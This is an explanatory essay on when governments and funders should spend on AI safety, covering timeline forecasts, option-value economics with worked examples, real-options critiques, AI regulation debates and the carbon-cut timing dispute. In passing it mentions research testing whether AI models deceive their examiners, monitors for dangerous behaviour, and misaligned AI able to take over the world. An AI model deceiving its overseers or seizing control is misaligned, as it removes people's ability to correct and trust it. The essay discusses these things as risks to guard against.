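# When to front-load AI safety effort and when to wait until risks are visible

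## The timing question and what it depends on

Advanced AI may become capable of harm on a very large scale, and anyone who wants to prevent that harm has to decide when to act as well as how. A government with a budget for AI safety could spend it this year on alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, and on a public body to inspect the companies that build the most capable systems. Or it could hold most of the money until the danger is clearer, then pay for research and inspection suited to the systems that exist by then. A charitable foundation faces the same choice, and so, on a smaller scale, does a student deciding between a long doctorate and a job at a laboratory.

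Front-loading means doing a larger share of safety work early, before anyone has observed the danger it addresses. Deferral means postponing the work until people know more or can observe the danger. A government can do some of each, for example by spending a third of its safety budget now and keeping the rest for later. A government that defers is usually waiting for a visible risk, meaning a danger with enough evidence to convince decision-makers who were not already convinced. Specialists can believe in a danger for years before it becomes visible in this sense.

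How long the government can safely wait depends on two stretches of time. The first, which the field calls "timelines", is the time until AI transforms the world. The second, "takeoff", is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord described a fast takeoff as lasting months, weeks or days, and a slow one as lasting years or decades. Either speed can go with any timeline. Human-level AI could be twenty years away and then be far surpassed within a month, or it could arrive next year and improve gradually for a decade.

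### Four kinds of effort

Safety work includes activities that go out of date at very different rates, so the best time for one may be a poor time for another.

In research on specific systems, researchers study a particular model or family of models, for instance by testing whether it deceives the people examining it or by building a monitor that flags dangerous behaviour. The results are useful immediately, but a change in technology can make them worthless. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, points out that nine years earlier there were no large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. He expects major changes in the core technology over the next nine years too.

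Foundational research addresses questions that do not depend on one design, such as what it would take for a very capable system to accept correction from people. It should stay useful longer, though nobody can be sure in advance which questions are independent of the design. It is also slow. Ord lists it alongside completing a PhD, founding an organisation and nurturing a new research field as work that can have large benefits, but only after a number of years.

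General-purpose capacity consists of people, money, institutions and knowledge that can be used against whichever danger appears. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their advice. Savings are general-purpose capacity too, so deferring spending can be a form of preparation. But a government that saves its money may still lack trained researchers to spend it on.

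The best date for rules and institutions, such as laws, regulators and treaties, depends on politics as much as on technical knowledge. Ord imagines transformative AI arriving in 2035, in a world where different companies may lead the industry and double-digit unemployment may have changed what voters will accept from a regulator. A law written closely around the companies of 2026 could fit that world badly. But the thinking behind a rule can start long before the rule does. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord described how the United States and the Soviet Union sawed nuclear bombers in half and left the pieces on the runway so that the other side's spy planes could see they were being scrapped. He thinks people find such solutions only after thinking about verification for a long time, and this one also had to wait until both governments were willing to destroy weapons they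 had already paid for.

### Why a timeline is a distribution

Nobody knows when AI will transform the world, so a timeline should be a probability distribution over many dates. People summarize it as one year for convenience, and it matters which year they choose. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. AI forecasts usually peak early and then trail off over many decades, so the median falls later than the mode.

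The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress. When it revised its forecasts, some press reports confused the two measures, comparing the old mode with the new median, and so misstated how far the group had changed its mind. The group complained about this in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

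Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, has published his full probability distribution for when AI will equal or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. In the version that Ord reproduced in March 2026, the most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 per cent chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, with a 10 per cent chance that it would come within a year and another 10 per cent that it would take more than 25 years. Ord also divided the distribution by American presidential term: 28 per cent for the current term, 35 per cent for the next, 13 per cent for the one after that, and 24 per cent for everything later. By these numbers, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of planning for the wrong one.

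Ord's own distribution is for a different event, the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with a one-in-ten chance that it comes within 3 years and a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 100. The difference in events explains part of the eight-year gap between the two medians, since some time may pass between AI that matches the best experts and AI that meets Ord's threshold. Ord picked the later threshold, which he described to Wiblin as "the deadline for alignment", because he wants to know how long people have to get useful work done.

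That choice of event affects when to spend. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several meanings of "timelines", including the time until a system with a particular ability exists, until AI affects the physical world, and until a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. Safety work has to be ready by the point of no return, which could come before most people notice anything unusual.

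Both forecasts have later versions, and Kokotajlo's has changed a good deal. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's median dates for expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI systems had improved at programming faster than the group expected. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved them slightly earlier again. It also clarified that the dates now assume progress as fast as technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it.

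The largest shift came in November, after the independent evaluator METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, worked out in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) how much of this speed-up was due to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November was below 4 per cent. They now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. In March, Kokotajlo, who had been the most bullish of them, gave that at most a 27 per cent chance.

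When Ord spoke to Wiblin in July, four months before METR's report, his median was still 2038, although he said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. Mowshowitz, who has read the report, thinks the new forecasts point in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than only possible.

It would be rash to treat the November numbers as final. According to the AI Futures Project's history, Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020, 2027 by the end of 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026, before it moved earlier again. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that professional-grade forecasters, AI researchers and Todd himself had all expected slower progress than occurred. Those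 who had been too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and only slightly. This is a reason to take the early dates in the distribution seriously, but it does not rule out the later ones. Mowshowitz, who is far more worried about 2027 than Ord is, still calls it a bad plan to assume that the crucial events will happen that year and to have no fallback if they do not.

### Acting early and waiting

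The case for acting early starts from the possibility that acting later will be too late. Ord compares a minister who picks the most comfortable credible timeline to a mayor who ignores a 20 per cent chance that the volcano beside the town will erupt next year. He also thinks the minister cannot wait for the experts to agree, because the uncertainty is very unlikely to lift until the events are upon us, when only the most knee-jerk responses will remain. He therefore advises governments to hedge against an early arrival. Building capacity now may also increase the total work that people eventually do on a risk, according to the EA Forum entry *Timing of existential risk mitigation*.

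People who would rather wait can accept that the danger is real but object that early work is often misdirected. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede that when nobody knows what form the threat will take, specific work done today may not help at all. The EA Forum entry adds that only people alive now can deal with present dangers, while others can deal with future dangers later and will understand them better. On this view, it makes sense to fix the problems of existing systems and leave the rest of the money to better-informed successors.

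The case for waiting used to rest partly on how far away human-level AI seemed. Ord, drawing on an essay by Helen Toner, recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "long timelines" saw no sign of human-level AI in the next 30 years and thought it premature to work on controlling it. People with "short timelines" expected it in 10 to 20 years and so wanted to start at once. Today, many people with long timelines expect it in 10 or 20 years. Anyone who still favours waiting therefore has to argue from what we would learn in the meantime.

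A little arithmetic shows how much it would have to teach. Let F(t) be the probability that the deadline has passed t years from now. A project that takes L years to produce anything useful is in time with probability 1 − F(L). Ord applies this to writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have a real impact. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would have had with no deadline. If the author first waits w years, the chance of being in time falls to 1 − F(L + w). Waiting pays only if it makes the work better by a factor of more than

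(1 − F(L)) / (1 − F(L + w)).

If the author of the five-year book had put off starting it for seven years from March 2026, it would have its effect around 2038, Ord's median, with a 50 per cent chance of being in time. The delayed book would have to be 1.6 times as valuable as the prompt one to justify the wait. Under Kokotajlo's March figures, a project due at the end of the current presidential term had a 72 per cent chance of beating his deadline, and the same project four years later had a 37 per cent chance, so the delay would have to nearly double its value. Under the November forecasts, the delay would have to add even more. Waiting may easily double the value of research that depends heavily on the design of the final system, but it seems unlikely to double the value of training a generation of researchers, since a later start does little to improve the training.

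The formula needs two inputs besides the timeline. One is the lead time L, the time between starting work and being able to use its result. It ranges from weeks for a test of an existing model to many years for a new field or a treaty. The other is how much waiting would improve the work, through better knowledge of the threat and better tools for studying it.

The formula also assumes that the government commits to a date, but a government that waits can watch for warnings and move sooner if they come. The value of keeping that choice open, called option value, is small if the danger never becomes visible or becomes visible too late to finish the work. Irreversibility is a reason both to wait and to act early, because money spent on the wrong research cannot be recovered and a catastrophe cannot be undone. The formula leaves out what everyone else will be doing. If a visible risk would attract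 much more money and talent, a unit of effort may have more leverage, meaning a larger effect on the outcome, in scenarios where those resources have no time to arrive. How likely those scenarios are depends largely on the speed of takeoff.

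## The value of waiting when both spending and harm are irreversible

A government that can watch for warnings and change course is better placed than one that commits to a date, and economists have had a method for calculating the difference since the 1970s. To take invented figures, suppose the government thinks a particular danger from AI has a 0.2 probability of being real. If it is real and nobody has prepared, the loss will be 100, in the same units as the government's spending. A safety programme would cost 10 and, if it starts now, avert 80 per cent of the loss.

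Doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20. If the government starts the programme now, it pays 10 for certain and still bears the remaining loss of 20 if the danger is real:

10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14.

The programme passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since it costs 10 and averts an expected loss of 16. But suppose the government will learn next year, for certain and at no charge, whether the danger is real, and that the programme would work just as well if it started then. The government can wait and pay only if it has to:

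0.2 × (10 + 20) = 6.

Waiting saves 8 on average, because in four cases out of five the danger is not real and a government that waited keeps the 10 it would otherwise have wasted.

### Where option value comes from

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, identified this kind of gain in decisions about developing land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later set out the model in its simplest form. An owner must choose whether to develop a tract of land now or preserve it, without knowing how much either use will be worth later. The owner learns this at the start of a second period and can then develop the land if it was preserved, but cannot restore it if it was developed. Claude Henry published the same idea in 1974 and called it the irreversibility effect.

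Let P and D be the second-period benefits of preserving and developing. An owner who has preserved the land, and who will choose after learning both values, can expect E[max(P, D)], the average of whichever turns out better. An owner who has preserved the land but will choose without learning anything can expect only max(E[P], E[D]), the better of the two averages. The difference,

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]),

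is the option value of preserving the land. It is never negative, because an informed choice is on average at least as good as an uninformed one.

The same formula gives the 8 in the AI example. The programme has a net benefit of 70 if the danger is real (80 of harm averted, less the cost of 10) and −10 if it is not, while doing nothing has a net benefit of zero. If the government must decide before learning whether the danger is real, it runs the programme, with an expected net benefit of 0.2 × 70 − 0.8 × 10 = 6. If it can learn first, it runs the programme only when the danger is real, and the expected net benefit is 0.2 × 70 = 14, which is 8 higher.

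Arrow and Fisher called their measure quasi-option value because economists already used "option value" for a different quantity that depends on people's dislike of risk. Quasi-option value doesn't depend on that dislike, since the government in the example cares only about averages and still gains 8 by waiting. According to Fisher, many economists have since dropped the "quasi".

Research on corporate investment reached the same idea separately, and its standard text is Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) illustrates the idea with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the factory's expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so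 building it immediately brings an expected net gain of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen brings an expected net gain worth $386 today.

Business schools usually teach that a firm should invest whenever a project is worth at least what it costs, but that rule gives the wrong answer here. By building today, the firm gives up an opportunity worth $386, which Pindyck counts as part of the cost. The full cost is then $800 + $386 = $1,186, more than the factory is worth. Waiting is better only because the firm can later decide not to build. If it waited a year and then built at either price, its expected gain would be only about $273.

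Pindyck's method also applies to the safety programme. Compared with doing nothing, acting now gains 6 and waiting gains 14. The full cost of acting now is therefore the 10 spent plus the 14 given up by not waiting, or 24, against a benefit of 16. An irreversible investment is worth making now only if its benefit exceeds its own cost plus the value of waiting, which can be large. In simulations with reasonable figures, *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) found that a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

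The two lines of work use different language, but Fisher showed that their formulas are equivalent. Being able to postpone a decision is useful only if the decision-maker expects to learn something, and learning is useful only if they can still act on it.

### When the harm is irreversible too

Pindyck's firm loses a year's revenue by waiting, but next year it can build exactly the same factory. Safety work may not keep so well. By the time the government learns that the danger is real, the dangerous systems may be in use everywhere, with too little time left to finish the research. Suppose that late work averts only 30 per cent of the loss. Waiting then costs

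0.2 × (10 + 70) = 16,

which is worse than the 14 from acting now, even though the information is still perfect and free. McDonald and Siegel's factor of two would mislead the government here. The programme's benefits are only 1.6 times its cost, yet starting it at once is right.

Waiting saves an expected 0.8 × 10 = 8 in unnecessary spending. If late work averts a share e of the loss, waiting also adds expected harm of 0.2 × 100 × (0.8 − e). These amounts are equal when e is 0.4, so waiting is better only if late work would avert more than 40 per cent of the loss. This applies a general rule from Bernanke (1980), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, that investing is worthwhile only when deferring would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

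Irreversible harm reverses the argument for waiting, because waiting can then be the choice that cannot be undone. The prospect of learning favours holding back in Pindyck's model, where spending is irreversible, but favours protecting land in Arrow and Fisher's model, where development is irreversible. A government that defers safety work keeps its money but lets the danger grow, and it may be unable to reverse the result. The OECD notes in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis that both the benefits at stake and the costs of a policy can be irreversible.

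As the potential harm grows, it comes to outweigh the money that waiting might save. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, waiting would still avoid only 8 in unnecessary spending, and it would be justified only if late work could avert more than 76 per cent of the loss. For a danger that threatened most of humanity, the risk of wasting a safety budget would hardly matter. A funder might still hold back because the money could do more good against another danger, but that reason concerns priorities more than timing.

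The value of waiting also depends on how much of the spending is sunk. Pindyck's example of a sunk cost is a steel plant, which can only be used to make steel. A set of tests built for one family of AI models is similar, but a trained researcher can move to another problem. If half of the programme's cost went on people and equipment that would be just as useful elsewhere, waiting would avoid waste of only 4, and the break-even would rise from 40 to 60 per cent. The case for waiting is therefore weaker for general-purpose capacity than for work on specific systems.

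All these figures assume that the government learns the truth in time. Suppose instead that, when the danger is real, a warning arrives in time with probability q, and that late work is as effective as early work. With a warning the government pays 10 and bears a loss of 20. Without one it bears the full 100. Waiting then costs

0.2 × [30q + 100(1 − q)] = 20 − 14q.

This is less than 14 only when q exceeds 6/14, or about 0.43. If late work averts 60 per cent of the loss instead of 80, q has to exceed 0.6. With a loss of 1,000 and fully effective late work, the warning would have to arrive about 95 per cent of the time. We need evidence, not just the formula, to judge whether real warnings are nearly that dependable.

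The government does not have to choose between the full programme and nothing. Suppose that by spending 2 now it can keep late work as effective as early work, perhaps by training inspectors and passing the laws they would need. If the warning is sure to come, the total is

2 + 0.2 × (10 + 20) = 8.

That beats both acting now, at 14, and waiting unprepared, at 16. Preparation would still be the better choice at any price below 8. But if the warning is uncertain, with reliability q, the cost becomes 22 − 14q, which is below 14 only when q exceeds about 0.57. If the warning is less reliable than that, the government should start the full programme now.

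Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, finds a similar middle course for companies deciding when to adopt AI. In the model, a company can deploy AI fully, wait, or run a small pilot that teaches its staff how to use the technology later. Waiting keeps the company's choices open but teaches its staff nothing. The pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of the skills it builds exceeds its cost. In the safety example, preparation costs 2 and, if a warning is certain, cuts the expected cost of waiting from 16 to 6. The policy proposal *Radical Optionality* applies much the same reasoning to governments.

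### How the prospect of learning changes early effort

So far the government has faced an all-or-nothing choice. For such choices, Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that the prospect of better information can only discourage an irreversible step. Someone who has already committed can't use new information, so better information can only add to the value of waiting. Epstein found the same tendency when a planner can pave any amount of farmland but can never turn a road back into a farm. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land it paves now.

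Epstein showed that the prospect of better information can lead a person to save less, even though saving lets them decide later what to do with the money. In the example, the person spreads their wealth over three periods and will learn something about investment returns before the second. Expecting to learn is therefore not always a reason to keep as much as possible in reserve.

How the prospect of more information affects saving depends on how quickly the value of an additional dollar falls as spending rises. Economists measure this by relative risk aversion, written α. When α is 1, doubling a person's spending halves the value of one more dollar. When α is above 1, the value falls by more than half. Epstein found that the prospect of more information increases saving if α is below 1, reduces it if α is above 1, and has no effect if α is 1.

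In a simplified version, a foundation expects to learn enough to double what each saved dollar achieves. An extra dollar saved will then do twice as much, but so will the rest of the savings, which leaves less need for the extra dollar. Together, the two effects multiply the value of saving one more dollar by 2^(1 − α). If α is 0.5, that value rises by about 41 per cent, and the foundation should save more. If α is 2, the value halves, and the foundation can spend more on present dangers because better knowledge will let it meet much of the future need with less money.

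*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that learning favours flexibility more widely than economists had recognised, but that the effect fails when people are very reluctant to shift spending between periods. So "we will know more later" is an incomplete argument for a safety funder to save. The funder also has to say how fast the value of further work would fall as the budget grew.

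Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that in Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Two economic models of AI adoption lead to different conclusions largely because one includes this assumption and the other does not. In both, the irreversible step is adopting AI, so waiting means adopting AI more slowly rather than doing safety work later.

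Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that time alone reveals whether AI will cause a disaster. If AI does cause one, some industries will be unable to go back to their old technology, much as schools might be unable to give up chatbots after discovering that chatbots harm learning. The best policy is to adopt AI slowly at first and speed up as years pass without a disaster, even for a planner who is indifferent to risk. Faster technical progress can make slower adoption optimal, because in their model a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

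*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that society discovers harms only by using AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 0.3 chance of being harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 4 per period. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.3 × 4) but shows whether AI is harmful. If society can then abandon harmful AI, it has a 0.7 chance of gaining 1 in the second period, for an expected total of 0.5. That is better than never adopting AI, which gains nothing and leaves society unaware of whether AI is harmful. If society cannot abandon AI once adopted, it faces the expected loss of 0.2 in both periods and is better off not adopting it.

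Gans's argument works for harms that society can notice, survive and reverse, such as a rise in fraud, but it doesn't justify letting a catastrophe happen in order to learn about it. It does expose a weakness in the case for deferring safety research. Much of what people know about how AI systems misbehave comes from researchers who look for misbehavior, so a government that postpones the research may also delay the knowledge it is waiting for.

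### Whether safety effort is a real option

A real option applies the idea of a share option to a practical decision. A share option gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, complained that management writers were applying the term "real option" to almost any investment made in stages. The owner of a share option cannot change what the share is worth, can look up its price at any time, and knows when the option expires. Few business projects are this clear-cut. Tewari condenses their argument into three conditions: the holder must have a credible right to act later, a bounded downside, and a real decision to make when the time comes.

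Simply deferring safety work does not fit the first two conditions well. No contract guarantees that a government will be able to act later. When the warning comes, the legislature may be deadlocked, the AI companies may be too powerful to restrain, or the chance to act may already have passed without anyone noticing. The downside is also not bounded, because a government that spends nothing and waits can still lose 100, whereas the buyer of a share option can lose only the price of the option.

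Early safety work is closer to a true option, because its funder can lose at most the 10 spent on the programme, or the 2 spent on preparation. The language of options describes a small early investment better than it describes waiting, although people often use it to defend waiting.

The third condition is harder for early work to meet, because its funder must be willing to stop. Adner and Levinthal argue that success can prove a project's worth, but nothing can prove that a project would have failed if it had continued. A research team that misses its target can always say that another two years would have been enough. The careers of the people running a project also depend on it, while the executives above them see it as one bet among many. At one technology company, managers had a "death row" of projects that everyone had agreed to end but that kept getting reprieves.

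Alignment research is vulnerable to the same problem, since no experiment can show that a general approach will never work. A foundation that funds ten approaches, intending to keep the best two, holds options only if it stops funding the other eight. Adner and Levinthal suggest fixing a project's scope, milestones and deadline in advance. They admit that this can cut off valuable discoveries that nobody was looking for, which even a failed project can produce. That drawback seems serious for foundational research and smaller for a project with a definite product, such as a monitor for one kind of dangerous behaviour.

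Adner and Levinthal also distinguish "wait and see", where the uncertainty resolves by itself, from "act and see", where the option holder must act to resolve it. Options theory fits the first case best. Much of the uncertainty in AI safety is of the second kind, since there is no daily market price that tracks the danger.

### Two uses of the theory for AI rules

The same theory has supported opposite advice about AI regulation. In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold a real option, because they can make a rule now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. The benefits of a new rule therefore have to justify both its direct costs and the loss of that flexibility. Rinehart accepts that technology moves faster than law but thinks waiting is often the best response to a widening gap. American regulators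 still have some power in the meantime, since more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on AI.

In *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Gibson and Tang (2025) think the possibility of "near-existential" harm makes ordinary cost-benefit analysis hard to apply. They advise policymakers to err on the side of caution. They also treat regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. A government using their approach would keep monitoring what its rules achieve and reconsider them when the evidence changed.

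Rinehart disagrees with Gibson and Tang because they emphasize different kinds of irreversibility. Rinehart counts the cost of a premature rule, which corresponds to the 8 in unnecessary spending that waiting avoids, and gives almost no weight to harm that arrives before the regulator acts. Gibson and Tang give most weight to that harm, and they expect governments to be able to correct a rule that turns out badly.

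Each position depends on an unproven assumption. Rinehart's argument requires rules to be hard to reverse, because a regulator who could easily repeal a bad rule would give up little by trying it. Companies cannot recover the money they spend on compliance, and laws often outlive their usefulness. But legislatures do amend laws, and Rinehart does not show that an AI law would be harder to undo than the harm it was meant to prevent. Rinehart also acknowledges that a regulator who keeps the option to wait leaves companies uncertain about future rules, and Pindyck found that this kind of uncertainty can make firms delay their own investments.

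Rinehart devotes one sentence to existential risks, saying that detection matters more than prevention. The worked example suggests that detection is worth much less when a government isn't ready to respond, for instance because it has yet to hire inspectors. If late work averts 80 per cent of the loss, a perfect detector reduces the expected cost of waiting from 20, the figure with no warning, to 6. If late work averts only 30 per cent, the same detector reduces it only to 16, and the government would still have done better to act at the start.

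Gibson and Tang have the opposite difficulty, because their approach depends on governments being willing to abandon rules. Adner and Levinthal's evidence from companies gives little reason to expect that. The officials who enforce a rule and the firms that have already paid to comply with it may both want to keep it. A legislature can force the decision by making the rule expire unless a majority votes to renew it. Rinehart's regulator would need a date by which a government that has chosen to wait must either act or explain why it is still waiting.

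## What the dispute over the timing of carbon cuts showed

Governments have faced this kind of choice over when to cut carbon emissions. Money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover, but a stable climate is also hard to restore once carbon dioxide has built up in the air. In the late 1990s, two groups of researchers published conflicting answers in *Nature*, and economists have argued about the question since.

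The dispute began with the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. In this 1992 treaty, governments agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but did not say what that level was. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, drew up illustrative routes to several possible levels, from 350 to 750 parts per million (ppm) of CO2 in the air. According to the IPCC's *Stabilization of Atmospheric Greenhouse Gases* (1997), the concentration was about 280 ppm before industrialisation and about 360 ppm by the mid-1990s.

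### The case for cutting later

Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, pointed out that nobody had checked whether the IPCC's routes made a realistic transition away from fossil fuels. They worked out new routes to the same concentrations, in which emissions followed a forecast that assumed no climate policy for some years and then fell more steeply. Wigley (2019), in *The WRE concentration stabilization profiles*, later recalled that the higher the target concentration, the longer emissions could follow that forecast.

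*The Optimal Timing of Greenhouse Gas Emission Abatement* (Tol, 1998) lists the four reasons given for thinking that later cuts would be cheaper. One is that power stations last for decades, and closing them early wastes money. A government that waits for a coal plant to wear out pays only the extra cost of replacing it with a clean plant rather than another dirty one.

Technical progress and discounting also favour delay. Suppose a cut costs $100 today and progress lowers that cost by 1 per cent a year. In 25 years the cut will cost $78. If money earns 5 per cent a year, a government can cover that by setting aside $23 now.

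The last reason is that oceans and plants absorb part of the carbon people emit, so carbon emitted earlier has more time to leave the air. The IPCC calculated that the world could emit 870 billion tonnes of carbon between 1991 and 2100 on the IPCC's own route to 550 ppm, and 990 billion, or 14 per cent more, on the later-cutting route. For a 450 ppm target, the gain was only 20 billion tonnes. Even the larger gain was not much bigger than the uncertainty about how oceans and land would respond to warming, which the IPCC put at 100 billion tonnes or more.

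This argument compared only the costs of reaching a target that planners already knew, and it did not count the damage from faster warming along the way. It also did not recommend doing nothing. Tol notes that waiting for plants to wear out and for technology to improve makes sense only if someone prepares the replacements. The IPCC likewise thought that even the later routes required cleaner new equipment and a sustained commitment to research from the start. Wigley and colleagues were therefore closer to the government in the earlier safety example that spends 2 on preparation than to the one that waits unprepared.

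### Inertia and an uncertain target

In *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997) changed two assumptions. They assumed that rapid change was expensive in itself and that planners did not yet know the target.

In their model, the cost of cutting emissions in a given year is proportional to

x² + D²A².

Here x is the share of emissions cut that year, A is the increase in that share since the year before, and D measures, in years, how slowly the energy system changes. The x² term is the lasting cost of running a cleaner economy, and D²A² is the cost of the transition to it.

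Suppose a country goes from no cuts to a 40 per cent cut in equal yearly steps over T years. Each step is 0.4/T, so the adjustment costs add up to 0.16D²/T. Halving the time available doubles the total, and raising D from 20 years to 50 makes it more than six times as large.

Existing models behaved as though D were about 20 years, which is reasonable for cars, appliances and power stations. Ha-Duong and colleagues thought D was closer to 40 to 60 years, because buildings and roads last longer than power stations, and new energy sources had historically taken about 50 years to grow from 1 per cent to 50 per cent of their eventual potential. They ran the model with D at 20 and 50 years, discount rates of 3 and 5 per cent, and technical progress of 1 per cent a year.

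| What planners know about the CO2 ceiling | Best cut in 2020 | Added cost of starting in 2020 instead of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| It is 450 ppm | 19–24% | 25–72% |
| It is 550 ppm | 3–7% | 2–10% |
| It is 450, 550 or 650 ppm with equal probability, and they will learn which in 2020 | 9–14% | – |

Planners who know that the ceiling is 550 ppm should do little at first, much as Wigley and colleagues advised, but they should cut two to three times as much if 550 is only the average of three possible ceilings. A planner who prepares for 650 and then discovers that the ceiling is 450 has to squeeze decades of change into a much shorter time, while the opposite mistake wastes a modest amount on early cuts. The result held under a different cost formula, in which change incurs no adjustment costs as long as it keeps pace with the normal replacement of equipment. The best cut under uncertainty was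 then 6 to 15 per cent, compared with 2 to 4 per cent for a known ceiling of 550.

How much to cut early depends heavily on when planners will learn the ceiling. With D at 50 and a 3 per cent discount rate, they should cut emissions by 14 per cent in 2020 if they will learn it that year, and by 21 per cent in 2020 if they won't learn it until 2035. Uncertainty about the target is therefore a reason to do more early, but a weaker one if the uncertainty will soon be resolved. People who say "we should wait until we know more" should say how soon they expect that to be, because their argument depends on it.

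In *Hedging and tolerable windows*, Yohe reports a less dramatic result from Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum. Economists there compared several models and found that guarding against a very damaging but improbable outcome added only a small premium to the best carbon tax. Part of the difference is probably due to the odds assumed. Ha-Duong and colleagues gave the strict ceiling a one-in-three chance and required planners to meet it at any cost, so much of the urgency they found arguably came from their assumptions.

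Both sides based arguments on how long equipment lasts. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, an American policy institute, observed in *Capital cycles and the timing of climate change policy* (2002) that rapid cuts can force companies to retire equipment early, while delay lets them build more facilities that will be expensive to replace. Equipment lifetimes also depend on policy. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes how British power companies closed old coal plants in the 1990s after sulphur rules made them choose between refitting the plants and retiring them. A government that is waiting for old plants to wear out may therefore be able to hasten their closure through its own rules.

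Delay also changes which sectors make the cuts. Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha-Duong (1998), in *Decision making under uncertainty and inertia constraints*, modelled the economy as a flexible sector, industry, and a rigid one, transport. After a 20-year delay, industry had to make the additional cuts because transport could not change quickly enough.

### When progress depends on acting

Wigley and colleagues expected alternatives to fossil fuels to become cheaper with time. But if a technology becomes cheaper only because people build and use it, its price will not fall while every government waits. Suppose the cost of solar panels is falling by 3 per cent a year. If the cost falls whatever governments do, a $100 panel will cost $74 after ten years of waiting. If it falls only as manufacturers gain experience, and every government waits, the panel will still cost $100.

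Economists call this induced technical change. The models that the IPCC reviewed in 1997 left it out, so technology in them improved at the same rate with or without limits on emissions. The IPCC thought that including it might justify larger early cuts, but that the size of the effect was "far from clear".

Economists still disagreed in later work. In *Induced Technical Change and the Cost of Climate Policy*, Sue Wing simulated the American economy under a carbon tax and, unlike others, found a large benefit from the research the tax encouraged. Tol found that the best timing depends on where technical progress comes from. If it comes from research that a government can buy separately, the government should fund the research early and leave more of the cuts for later. If it comes from practice at cutting emissions, which economists call learning by doing, early cuts have an added benefit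 because they make later ones cheaper. But cheaper later cuts are also a reason to postpone some cuts, and when Tol made the learning effect strong enough, the best plan had smaller early cuts.

Schwoon and Tol then combined learning by doing with inertia in *Optimal CO2-abatement with socio-economic inertia and induced technological change*. Ha-Duong and colleagues had expected this combination to justify even larger early cuts, but learning by doing had only a small, perhaps negative, effect on them. So induced progress weakens the case for simply waiting, but it supports early research and trials more clearly than it supports doing most of the work right away.

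### Why an expensive option can come first

*When starting with the most expensive option makes sense* (Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte, 2017) gives a reason for early action that does not depend on technical progress. It shows that starting with the cheapest emission cuts and working up to the most expensive, as most people would, can be wrong when the cuts come from equipment that takes a long time to put in place.

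Let a be the stock of clean equipment, measured by the emissions it avoids each year, and let x be the amount that a country adds in a year. The stock changes by

x − δa,

where δ is the share that wears out each year. The country can choose x but cannot choose a directly, because it has to build the stock up over time. Building faster also raises the cost of each unit, since there are only so many skilled workers and production lines. The paper's example is insulating every building in a country, which would cost far more in three months than over three decades.

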